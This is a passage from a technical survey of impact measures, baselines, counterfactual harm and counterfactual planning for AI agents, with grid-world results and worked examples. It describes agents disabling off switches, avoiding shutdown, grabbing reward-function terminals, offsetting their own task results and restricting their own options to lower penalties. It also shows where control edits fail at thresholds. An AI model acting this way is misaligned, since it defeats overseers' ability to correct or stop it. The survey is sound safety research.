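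Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizers because it expects them to reduce performance significantly by restricting an agent's planning and execution across the board, and it doesn't expect the added safety to justify that loss. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, and the paper notes that most methods of this kind are untested in frontier systems. The size of the loss should depend on how often the base distribution already succeeds. If trusted people solve a problem in one attempt out of ten, a 0.1-quantilizer with an accurate utility function can solve it nearly every time. If they solve it once in a million attempts, q has to be about one in a million for similar reliability, and the guarantee then allows up to about a million times their expected harm.

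## Baselines for impact measures and the incentives they create

An impact measure subtracts λ · d(actual state, baseline state) from the task reward, and the designer chooses the weight λ, the deviation measure d and the baseline separately. The baseline is meant to separate the agent's effects from changes that would have happened anyway. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) intend the baseline to represent what happens by default, not what is safe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly distinguishes a reference for measuring impact from a standard for judging performance.

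### Measuring the deviation

Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It equals γ^N, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If there is no route, R is 0.

The simplest deviation measure is the unreachability of the baseline, 1 − R(actual; baseline). Any irreversible change brings it to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without a larger penalty. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to fix this:

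d = average over all states s of max{ R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0 }.

The relative reachability penalty is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach states, compared with the baseline. Suppose a room contains two vases, each either intact or broken, so there are four possible states. With both vases intact, which is the baseline here, the agent can reach all four. After breaking one it can reach only two, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 2/4. After breaking both it can reach only one, and the penalty is 3/4. The unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases, because the agent can't return to the baseline state.

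Attainable utility, a measure from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, uses reward functions in place of states:

d = average over reward functions r of | V_r(baseline) − V_r(actual) |,

where V_r is the most reward the agent could still collect if it pursued r from then on. The designer doesn't have to know the right reward function. Turner and colleagues generated 30 at random, on the theory that an action that damages the agent's ability to pursue many goals probably damages its ability to pursue the right one. In one of their tests, five random functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

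Relative reachability penalizes only losses in what the agent can do, while attainable utility penalizes gains too. If people are about to switch the agent off, avoiding shutdown increases what the agent can do, so a measure that penalizes only losses does not penalize avoiding shutdown. Designers can make either measure penalize only losses or both losses and gains.

### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the starting state of the world, when the agent began. Every later state is compared with it. The argument for this baseline is that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so the agent should leave it as it was. This works if the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise the agent may be penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

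Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid world that represents a sushi restaurant. A dish moves one square along a conveyor belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which has nothing to do with the sushi. But once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish. The agent can avoid that loss by taking the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

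A world with two states, X and Y, illustrates how the baseline affects the agent's incentives. By default the world changes from X to Y and can't change back, but the agent can block the change. If the baseline is the starting state X, relative reachability penalizes letting the change happen by 1/2, because X is no longer reachable. Blocking the change has no penalty, so the agent has an incentive to interfere. If the baseline is instead Y, the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing, there is no penalty for letting the change happen. The penalty for blocking it is (1 − γ)/2, because Y is still one step away.

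The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues turns this into a formal test. The test sets the task reward to zero, so the agent has no reason to do anything except reduce its penalty. If some policy then scores better than the default policy, there is an interference incentive.

### Inaction since the start

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had taken the no-op at every step since the start. The rationale is that the agent didn't cause changes that would have happened anyway. For example, a person eating sushi in a restaurant would also eat it in the baseline, so the agent isn't penalized for letting them and has no reason to take the sushi away.

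But the agent's task usually requires it to change something, and this baseline penalizes the intended change for as long as it lasts. In another grid world, a vase moves along a belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent receives a one-time reward of 50 for taking it off. In the baseline, nobody rescues the vase and it breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation.

Suppose the vase would have broken at the end of step 5, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each later step in which the vase is intact. In a 20-step episode, keeping the vase safe leads to a total penalty of 15. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt and it breaks at the end of step 8, the total penalty is only 3. The agent receives the reward of 50 either way, so its total return is higher if it lets the vase break, a behavior called offsetting.

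The deviation measure can remove this incentive. With γ = 1 and only losses counted, relative reachability does not penalize rescuing a vase, because the agent could still break it and so hasn't lost access to any state. With γ below 1, it gives a small penalty, because breaking the vase takes a few steps. If gains count as well, it always penalizes the rescue, because an intact vase makes more states reachable.

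### Inaction in place of the last action

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It is the state the world would be in now if the agent had taken the no-op instead of its last action, with its earlier actions unchanged. Once the vase is off the belt, the next baseline also has it off the belt, so doing nothing leaves the vase safe. This baseline penalizes each action only once and never penalizes doing nothing. Another justification is that it includes people's responses to the agent's earlier actions.

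The stepwise inaction baseline includes the consequences of the agent's earlier actions. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, a no-op at the last step would not have saved it, so the baseline contains a broken vase too, and the impact measure never penalizes the agent for breaking it.

The usual remedy is to simulate the future with inaction rollouts, which predict what happens if the agent does nothing from some state onwards. The designer compares a rollout from the actual state with one from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the rollout where the agent has let go of it, so the agent incurs the penalty when it lets go. Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single future step, while Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average over all future steps, which also covers later effects.

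In one example, an agent shuts down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary reward function gives a reward of 1 for each step it stays on. Without a rollout, the comparison assumes that after a no-op the agent would disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. If the comparison were with actual shutdown, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used.

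Rollouts have their own drawback. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent considers jumping, the rollout predicts what happens when it jumps and then does nothing, so the agent can't plan its landing. They suggest predicting an action's consequences with a different policy, such as the one the agent is currently following.

### Which combinations failed in grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested every pairing of these three baselines and three deviation measures in the sushi and vase worlds, and in a third world where a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out again. It can instead push the box aside and take a slightly longer route. The table shows in which worlds each pairing led to the undesired behaviour.

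| Baseline | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Box | Sushi | Sushi |
| Inaction since the start | Box; vase if γ < 1 | Vase, except with γ = 1 and only losses counted | Vase (only some of the time if only losses count) |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Box | None | None |

For each pairing, they tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. A failure therefore means that none of these weights worked well, but a success is weaker evidence because a real designer would have to find the right weight without that score.

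Unreachability failed in the box world with every baseline because both routes are irreversible. Even after pushing the box aside, the agent is on the wrong side of it and can't restore the starting state. Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline for the same reason. The starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty was constant and gave the agent no reason to interfere. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna called this an artifact of the grid world.

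In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached the goal. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to disable the switch when they counted only losses, but not when they counted all changes. However, counting all changes makes the agent put the rescued vase back, so no version of either measure passed both tests with this baseline.

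Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five grid worlds, starting from their full method and changing one choice at a time. The undesired behaviours were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

| Method | Baseline | Changes counted | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
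| Full method | Stepwise, with rollouts | All | None |
| Without rollouts | Stepwise | All | Off switch |
| Losses only | Stepwise, with rollouts | Losses | Off switch |
| Inaction variant | Inaction since the start | All | Vase |
| Starting-state variant | Starting state | All | Off switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability | Inaction since the start | Losses | Off switch, vase |
| No penalty | None | None | Crate, person, off switch |

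Relative reachability did worse than the full method, but it also used a different baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with their choices on both, so the comparison is weak evidence about reachability itself. The agent without a penalty passed the vase and pallet tests because the undesired behaviour in those tests comes from trying to reduce the penalty.

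The two sets of experiments agree on interference and offsetting, but differ on whether an agent with the starting-state baseline disables its off switch. When the penalty used attainable utility and counted all changes, Krakovna and colleagues' agent left the switch alone and Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. This result probably depends on implementation details.

On this evidence, the stepwise baseline with rollouts looked best, and researchers still use it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts a stepwise baseline because it avoids penalizing an action repeatedly and does not penalize inaction. But none of these tests required the agent to undo its own side effects.

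### The door and the red light

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that must open a door to leave a house and go to a store. If the door stays open, wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door after stepping outside.

With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the first comparison is between opening the door and doing nothing in the house. The vase breaks only in the rollout where the door is open, so the agent incurs the penalty for a broken vase as soon as it opens the door. At the next step, the agent is outside and the door is open. Doing nothing now leads to a broken vase, so the baseline includes one. If the agent walks away, the outcome matches the baseline and there is no further penalty. Closing the door doesn't cancel the earlier penalty, and if the measure counts all changes, saving the vase is penalized as a new deviation.

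The table gives the penalties when only the vase matters and a difference in its condition counts as 1.

| Baseline | Opening the door | Then walking away | Or closing the door first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, losses only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, all changes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Inaction since the start | 0 | 1 at each step after the vase breaks | 0 |

Changing the weight λ doesn't help. If λ is greater than the reward for reaching the store, the agent stays at home. If λ is smaller, the agent leaves and has no reason to close the door, which takes an extra step. The inaction baseline always compares the house with one whose door never opened, so closing the door avoids the penalty.

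*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) makes the same point with a higher-stakes driving example. A car has to get from A to B along a straight road, with a pedestrian crossing at a red light on the way. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed unless the agent acts. When the agent accelerates at A, the rollout predicts that the car will run the light and hit the pedestrian, so the agent receives the full penalty. At the light, doing nothing means driving on, so the baseline now includes the collision. Causing it adds no further penalty, while braking would probably add one. With the inaction baseline, the car is still parked at A and the pedestrian is unharmed, which gives the agent a reason to brake.

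In the discussion of that post, a commenter suggests comparing each outcome with the state just before the action. Hitting the pedestrian would then be a large change. Turner replies that shutdown would also be a large change, so the agent would have a strong incentive to avoid it.

### Good and bad offsetting

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting, because each brings the world closer to how it would have been without the agent. The agent should close the door, since opening it was only a means of getting to the store, but it should leave the vase off the belt, since saving the vase was the purpose of the task.

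Stepwise inaction removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting, undoing delayed effects and undoing the task's results, while inaction since the start creates an incentive for both. A designer therefore has to choose between letting the agent undo delayed effects and protecting the task's results. The starting-state baseline avoids this choice, since the vase is intact and the door is closed in that state, but it brings back the incentive for interference.

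Krakovna prefers to use inaction since the start as the baseline and change the task reward. In the vase world, the agent would receive a reward at every step when the vase is intact, not just once for rescuing it. If this reward is larger than the penalty for that step, the agent earns more by keeping the vase safe than by putting it back on the belt. In the AXRP interview, she describes the original reward as poorly designed. In an early version, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back to collect the reward again. She stopped this by changing the layout so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back.

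Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this solution. First, side effects can also occur after a task is complete, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also lead the agent to ignore them. Second, many tasks have no clear point of completion. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. The interviewer on AXRP adds that the benefits of something like a cancer cure come from what people do with it afterwards, which a designer can hardly list in advance. Krakovna agrees that this is difficult and says she doesn't have a good answer for which baseline is right.

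She also suggests keeping a one-time reward and restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives it. After the rescue, the baseline starts from a world where the vase is safe, so the agent has no incentive to undo the rescue. In the store example, the agent receives no reward until it arrives, so the baseline still starts from the house with its door closed, and the agent should close the door. This handles both examples, but only if rewards are rare and mark the actual completion of a task. If the designer added a small reward for leaving the house, the baseline would restart with the door open and the incentive to close it would disappear. The method also needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode to catch delayed effects.

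In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) propose a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited window and compares its plan with inaction over the same period. The agent would then close a door it had just opened, but would not try to reverse something it did years ago that people may have come to rely on. Effects that appear after the window would still go unpenalized. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal model to identify which states result from achieving the goal, and penalizing the agent only for undoing those. They describe this for tasks with a definite goal state and leave open how to handle other tasks.

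### Testing inaction since the start

Krakovna and colleagues built their 2020 method on the inaction baseline. The agent receives a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some state. If the agent could complete a task in n steps and a reference agent starting from the baseline state could do so in n′ steps, the bonus for that task is proportional to γ^max(n, n′). In a world without randomness, this bonus gives the same incentives as relative reachability and also rules out interference. Since max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, no policy can earn a larger bonus than the default policy.

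Without the baseline, the bonus for a task is just γ^n, and the agent took the sushi in every episode, compared with none when the baseline was included. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode on average without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. The baseline made no difference to side effects in the other worlds, which included a vase on the shortest path and puzzles with several boxes. These experiments support using the baseline to prevent interference, but they include neither the door nor the rescued vase, so they don't test the reasons for choosing this baseline over the stepwise one.

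Randomness makes it harder to choose a baseline. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person when that would happen, or break the vase itself when it wouldn't. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare the outcome with what would have happened on that occasion under the baseline policy. A simulator can replay the occasion to find out, but a real agent can't observe what would have happened.

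Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities rather than particular histories. In a chaotic world, any action, even an ordinary movement, leads to a very different course of events from inaction, so a strong penalty based on particular histories would stop the agent from acting at all. But comparing probabilities can miss effects that offset each other. If the agent protected the vase from the person but broke it equally often on other occasions, the overall chance of a broken vase would still be 10% and the measured impact on the vase would be zero.

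| Baseline | Blocks changes by others | Undoes its own success | Leaves delayed effects unpenalized | Has no reason to clean up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No | No | No |
| Inaction since the start | No | Yes, unless the task reward or deviation measure prevents it | No | No |
| Stepwise, without rollouts | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | No | No | No | Yes |
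| Inaction, restarted at each reward | No | No, if rewards mark completion | No, with rollouts at restarts and at the end | No, until the next reward |

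## What counts as doing nothing

Both inaction baselines need an inaction policy, a rule for which actions count as doing nothing. In a grid world, an agent that takes the no-op, or null action, stands still, but a driving system that sends no commands soon crashes the car.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that the stepwise baseline on a winding road always contains a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. It also receives no penalty for crashing. If the deviation measure includes both gains and losses, even steering round the bend counts as a large impact, because the agent can do far more with a working car than with a wrecked one.

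Starting the baseline earlier helps only in some cases. If the agent does nothing from the start, a parked car stays parked. But as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving, and then this baseline also includes a crash.

### Four candidates

The table compares four possible inaction policies for a driving system.

| Inaction policy | What the car does | What the designer has to know | Harms it excuses |
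|---|---|---|---|
| Null action | Leaves the road at the next bend | Which action is null, and what follows from it | Whatever would happen if the system froze |
| Never deployed | Stays in the garage, or someone else drives it | What people would have done without the system | Whatever would have happened without the system |
| Simple default policy | Follows the road | A competent policy for each task | The default policy's own failures |
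| Typical human operator | Drives as most people do | How operators behave in the same situations | Ordinary human mistakes |

The designer needs the least knowledge to use the null action, since they only have to predict what happens after one particular action. The other three avoid the automatic crash but are harder to specify.

Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed the second option in 2017, defining inaction as the system never having been turned on. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this is hard to express as a policy unless the environment already has a no-op. The definition also requires the designer to guess what people would have done without the system. The owner of a driving system might have driven, taken a train or stayed at home, and each gives a different baseline. The longer the system has been running, the more such guesses the designer has to make.

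For a car, following the road is a much better default than sending no commands. But Krakovna and colleagues say that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task, and "follow the road" doesn't apply to a drone or a chemical plant. Experts can design a safe policy for each case, though Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. Another option is to train a deliberately weak policy to represent normal behaviour. The impact measure would then resemble KL-regularized training with the weak policy as the reference, and would likewise depend on how good that policy is. If the weak policy follows the road but doesn't brake for pedestrians, the baseline will include hitting them.

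One advantage of using a human operator's policy as the default is that people can sometimes supply it directly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a person. Its reference is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. The proposal sets a standard for performance and doesn't measure impact, but the same policy could serve as an impact baseline. That baseline wouldn't penalize speeding if most operators speed, and it gives no guidance in situations that no operator has faced.

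### What happens by default, or what ought to happen

The choice among these candidates depends partly on what a baseline is for. Krakovna and colleagues take it to represent what happens by default, so the bad outcomes of doing nothing don't count as the agent's side effects. If a designer never deploys a system and someone dies in the meantime, the death isn't part of the system's impact. This baseline also doesn't depend on the task. Describing what ought to happen usually takes human input for each environment, and designers use impact measures largely to avoid that work.

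Lindner and colleagues argue instead that the baseline should be a safe policy, under which the system harms neither its surroundings nor itself. For tasks that need continuous control, they consider designing such a policy an open problem that researchers must solve before they can use impact measures there.

Ordinary moral judgement partly supports Lindner and colleagues, since killing someone by doing nothing seems different from doing nothing while someone dies. A defender of the default view can reply that the word "killing" already assigns responsibility, so the example is circular.

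The better choice probably depends on whether people have handed control to the system. A cleaning robot isn't responsible for the traffic outside, and penalizing it for accidents there would encourage it to interfere. When passengers let a system drive, it becomes responsible for the car, but choosing the null action as its baseline in effect assumes that it has no duty to keep steering. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the right baseline policy is often unclear, and leave the choice to future work.

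### Default actions in accounts of harm

Definitions of harm face the same choice. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the harm an action does to a person by comparing it with a default action:

harm = expected value of max{ 0, U(outcome under the default action) − U(actual outcome) },

where U is the person's utility and the expectation takes into account what actually happened. An agent can then maximize U − λ · harm, which has the same form as an impact measure that counts only losses.

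They illustrate the measure with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Compared with no treatment, the first has an expected harm of zero, because nobody who dies after receiving it would have lived without it. The second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the people it kills would have survived untreated.

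*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a case in which the choice of default reverses the verdict. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it within 8 seconds. Because the system allows its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to react, it doesn't alert him. It steers into the safety fence instead, which injures him much less severely than hitting the stationary car would have. Bob claims that he would have avoided both the car and the fence if the system had alerted him. We can set his utility at 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the car.

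| Default action | Bob's utility under the default | Harm from hitting the fence | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alert Bob, if his claim is true | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under Richens and colleagues' formula, the same action by the car helps Bob if the default is doing nothing and harms him if the default is alerting him.

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. For them, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome worse than the default utility and worse than some alternative outcome. If Bob's default is to be unhurt, the car harmed him. But it didn't "strictly" harm him if its only alternative was to do nothing, since that would have left him worse off. If his default utility were 0.5 or less, the car wouldn't have harmed him at all. Their account therefore also depends on the default, and they regard this as an advantage. A diner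 who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

One objection to the measure proposed by Richens and colleagues is that it always assigns zero harm to the default action. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default, the measured harm is zero, although the drug clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that they use the default only as a point of comparison and don't assume it is harmless or morally right. The default should be giving no drug when the question is whether the drug did harm, and following the guidelines when the question is whether the doctor was negligent.

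They object that the rival account classifies too much as harm. In their example, an officer doesn't swim out to save a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of cause that allows one to hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter didn't fire. The officer therefore counts as having harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way.

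Neither paper offers a general rule for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave it to the person asking the question, much as researchers choose the control group for a drug trial. The choice is relatively easy in medicine, where doctors already know what it means to give no drug, but harder for a driving system, which has no equally clear equivalent of a zero dose. Using a dose of zero as the default, they found that a lower dose of aripiprazole, a drug for psychosis, could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment's effect by only 2%.

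### An agent that restricts its own options

In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020), Stuart Armstrong argues that impact penalties can make an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that it would give up reward now to limit its own choices later. A well-chosen inaction policy would not remove this problem.

In his example, a robot receives a reward for reaching a blue button eight steps away. The penalty uses attainable utility with one auxiliary reward function, which rewards reaching a red button. If that reward is 1, the red button is worth γⁿ from n steps away, where γ is the discount factor. With the stepwise baseline, every move that changes this value adds a penalty.

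The direct path takes the robot from seven steps away from the red button to three, then back to seven, for a total penalty of 2(γ³ − γ⁷). A detour of 46 steps stays farther from the red button but delays the reward. Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next 12 turns, without using a turn to do so. The red button lies to the south, so the quickest way to reach it is now to wait just north of it until the block ends and then take three steps, which takes 15 turns in total. The robot receives one penalty of γ⁷ − γ¹⁵ for the block. Walking to the blue button then adds no further penalty, because at each step the robot could reach the red button equally soon whether it moved or waited.

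The totals below assume a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 5 for the blue button and a penalty weight of 1.

| Plan | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 0.839 | 0.605 | 0.234 |
| Detour | 0.000 | 0.417 | −0.417 |
| Block south, then direct path | 0.839 | 0.175 | 0.664 |

The robot would accept a loss of up to 0.43 in exchange for the block, although it never intended to go south and the block affects only what it could have done.

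The argument covers all three baselines. With the starting state or inaction since the start, the robot in the comparison stays on its first square, seven steps from the red button. The penalty at each step is |γ⁷ − γⁿ|, which adds up to about 1.04 on the direct path. The robot can lower this total by making sure it always needs at least seven turns to reach the red button. The starting-state baseline has no inaction policy, so a poor definition of inaction can't be the cause.

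In a second post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong explains that the penalty depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, so removing an action changes the penalty. A penalty that depended only on the state of the world, such as the number of broken vases, would be an ordinary reward function and give the agent no reason to restrict itself. Relative reachability should have the same problem as attainable utility, because it also depends on what the agent could do.

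One possible repair is to make the block part of the state of the world, so that the agent always has the same actions but "south" does nothing in some states. This makes the agent formally consistent, but Armstrong points out that it would still put itself into a state where "south" does nothing, so its behaviour is unchanged.

A commenter on the second post questions whether free restrictions exist, arguing that if a robot can break its own legs, the designers' model should include that action and its consequences. The commenter adds that the trick depends on what computes the penalty. An outside program could compute it as if the agent still had all its actions, so blocking some of them would gain the agent nothing. If the program did account for the agent's restrictions, the agent might promise never to do anything with a high penalty, and the program would drop those actions from the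 comparison.

Another commenter thinks self-restriction may sometimes be desirable, for instance if an agent gains power in one narrow way rather than in general. The robot's block is harmless in itself, but the worry is that it lowers the penalty without making the robot's actual path any safer.

Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole in measures that penalize an agent for increasing its own abilities. The agent can build a second agent that it doesn't control, then do nothing while the second agent changes the world. The loophole doesn't work against penalties for losing abilities.

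### Inaction for language-model agents

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 apply impact penalties to language-model agents, and those papers do little to settle what counts as inaction for such agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses attainable utility with "a distinguished baseline action", which the formal set-up takes as given. It also mentions dividing the penalty by the total utility attainable after that action. The choice of baseline would then affect both the penalty and its divisor. If the baseline action leaves the agent able to achieve very little, the divisor is small and almost every other action appears to have a large impact.

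*RLVP* (2026) avoids a baseline by penalizing specific actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command or making a call before its preconditions hold. It advises against penalizing a lack of progress, because the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps. With penalties but no reward for the outcome, the agents fell into an "inaction trap" and failed the task in every run. An agent that takes no steps never receives a penalty under this scheme, so only the outcome reward discourages inaction.

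Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string as the null action for a system that produces text. An empty string is easy to specify, but sending one can still have effects, as with the simulated teacher whose empty replies led the student to stop talking. An agent with access to files has the same problem as the car. If it has deleted the old copy of a database and hasn't yet written the new one, sending an empty string leaves the data missing. A stepwise baseline would then include the loss, so the agent would receive no further penalty for leaving the job unfinished.

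## Counterfactual planning and the choice of the edited world

An impact measure compares an agent's effects with a hypothetical course of events. In Holtman's counterfactual planning, the agent chooses its actions by planning in a hypothetical world, and the designers have to decide how that world differs from the real one.

Holtman describes each planner with two diagrams. One shows the learning world, where the agent acts and records what happens. For a deployed agent, the learning world is the real world. The other diagram shows the planning world. The agent's software rebuilds this world at every time step from the current state and a learned function that predicts each action's effects. If the designers change nothing, the planning world is an ordinary forecast. To make a counterfactual planner, they redraw some of the arrows in the planning world's diagram so that a cause no longer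 has its usual effect.

The learned function should still be as accurate as possible. Designers make most edits in the hand-written part of the model, so they don't have to find the concept of an off switch inside a neural network.

The diagrams also show the agent's incentives. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's actions through a feature of the planning world to the reward, the agent gains nothing in that world by controlling that feature. Holtman relies on published proofs of this rule and uses each planner's diagram to argue that the planner is safe. His paper contains no simulations.

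### Four planning worlds

| Planner | Edit to the planning world | Incentive this removes |
|---|---|---|
| Short time horizon | It ends after N steps | Investing in abilities that pay off later |
| Safety interlocks | Nothing ever stops the agent | Preventing a shutdown |
| Input terminal | The current reward function stays in force | Controlling which reward function people send |
| Oracle | People see a blank screen instead of the answer | Giving answers that make themselves come true |

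The short horizon makes oversight easier, because people only have to look for harmful plans that yield reward within N steps. Mistakes in how the reward function scores the distant future also do no immediate harm. If people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

The interlock planner can stop the agent through a button, a time limit in case the overseers can no longer act, or a limit on power. The power limit stops the agent when the total reward it expects in the planning world exceeds a ceiling, since a sudden jump suggests that it has found a way to do far more than people intended. The agent can still have an indirect incentive to block the button before coercing people, but Holtman expects this incentive to disappear if overseers would win every race to the button in the planning world. The interlocks can't stop a second agent that the first has already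 built and started, which he considers an unsolved problem.

Holtman argues that greater intelligence would not lead an agent to remove the interlocks for more reward. The reward function scores only what happens in the planning world, where the interlocks limit nothing, and the real agent performs the action that was best there, so a more intelligent agent would just make a better plan for the same false world. He says that expecting it to notice the interlocks limiting its reward confuses the real agent with the one in the planning world. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses a related case, in which a supervisor can override the actions of agents trained with common reinforcement learning algorithms. Some algorithms ignore the overrides completely, while others learn to avoid the ones that lower reward.

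The input terminal lets people replace the reward function when they find a mistake in it, which gives an ordinary planner a dangerous incentive to control the terminal. In Holtman's example, the agent can spend a time step making 10 paperclips, for a reward of 10, or entering a new reward function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at the next step. An ordinary planner enters the new function, and would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. In the edited planning world, the current function scores every future step, whatever anyone enters. The agent would gain nothing by entering a new function and would lose 10 paperclips, so it makes paperclips. When people send a new function, the agent uses it in its next planning world, so the correction still takes effect.

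This planner behaves identically to an agent in Holtman's earlier paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), which does include proofs and simulations. In one simulation, the people in the planning world attack the agent because they have no working terminal.

Edits that look protective can therefore backfire. Holtman warns that giving the people in the planning world powerful weapons could make the terminal planner more dangerous, even though it should make an agent less willing to start a fight. This is presumably because the agent would prepare for stronger attacks. He finds it easier to combine the terminal with the opposite edit, which deletes some of people's real weapons from the planning world so that the agent can't plan around them. For both edits, designers must be able to read and change the contents of the planning world, which may not be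 possible with a learned model.

### A faulty edit

An edit can remove one consequence of an off switch but leave another. Suppose pressing the switch sends the agent's software a stop command and makes the building cut the power. The designers delete the stop command from the planning world, but the learned function still predicts a power cut with probability p. Disabling the switch reduces the agent's reward by 1 unit, a shutdown reduces it by 10, and people are certain to press the switch.

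If p is zero, disabling the switch loses 1 and gains nothing, so the agent leaves it alone. In general, disabling the switch gains 10p − 1 on average, so the agent does it whenever p exceeds 0.1.

| Predicted probability of a power cut | Expected gain from disabling the switch | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | Leaves it alone |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | Leaves it alone |
| 0.09 | −0.1 | Leaves it alone |
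| 0.11 | 0.1 | Disables it |
| 0.5 | 4 | Disables it |

The edit gets steadily worse from the first row to the third, but the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Between 0.09 and 0.11, the agent goes from never disabling the switch to always disabling it. A planner takes the action with the highest expected reward, however small the margin, so it fails at a threshold rather than in proportion to the error.

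An agent that leaves the switch alone in every test may therefore have a perfect edit or one close to failing. This is a problem for the proposal in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) that regulators could require powerful AI systems in markets to use a "specifically incorrect world model". A regulator who only watched such a system's behavior couldn't tell p = 0 from p = 0.09.

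The threshold also depends on the stakes, because it equals the agent's loss from disabling the switch divided by its loss from a shutdown. If the agent's task became ten times as valuable, the threshold would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. An edit with p = 0.05 that had always worked would then fail, even though the edit itself had not changed.

When tampering could yield a reward of 10^10000, as in the paperclip example, almost any remaining way to tamper would be worth trying. Holtman recommends capping the reward per step, for example at 5,000, to make tampering less attractive. If the paperclip agent planned only one step beyond the current one, that cap would raise the threshold to about 0.2%. He also suggests putting sensors around the agent's hardware and penalizing any intrusion. If the penalty is 200 times the most the agent could gain by tampering, even a 99% chance of escaping detection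 doesn't make tampering worthwhile. But a very large penalty gives the agent a reason to build defences around the hardware, which could endanger bystanders.

### Predictions that nobody reads

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Rewarding it for accuracy can be risky, because an answer can cause the outcome it predicts or persuade its readers to release the system. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes an oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

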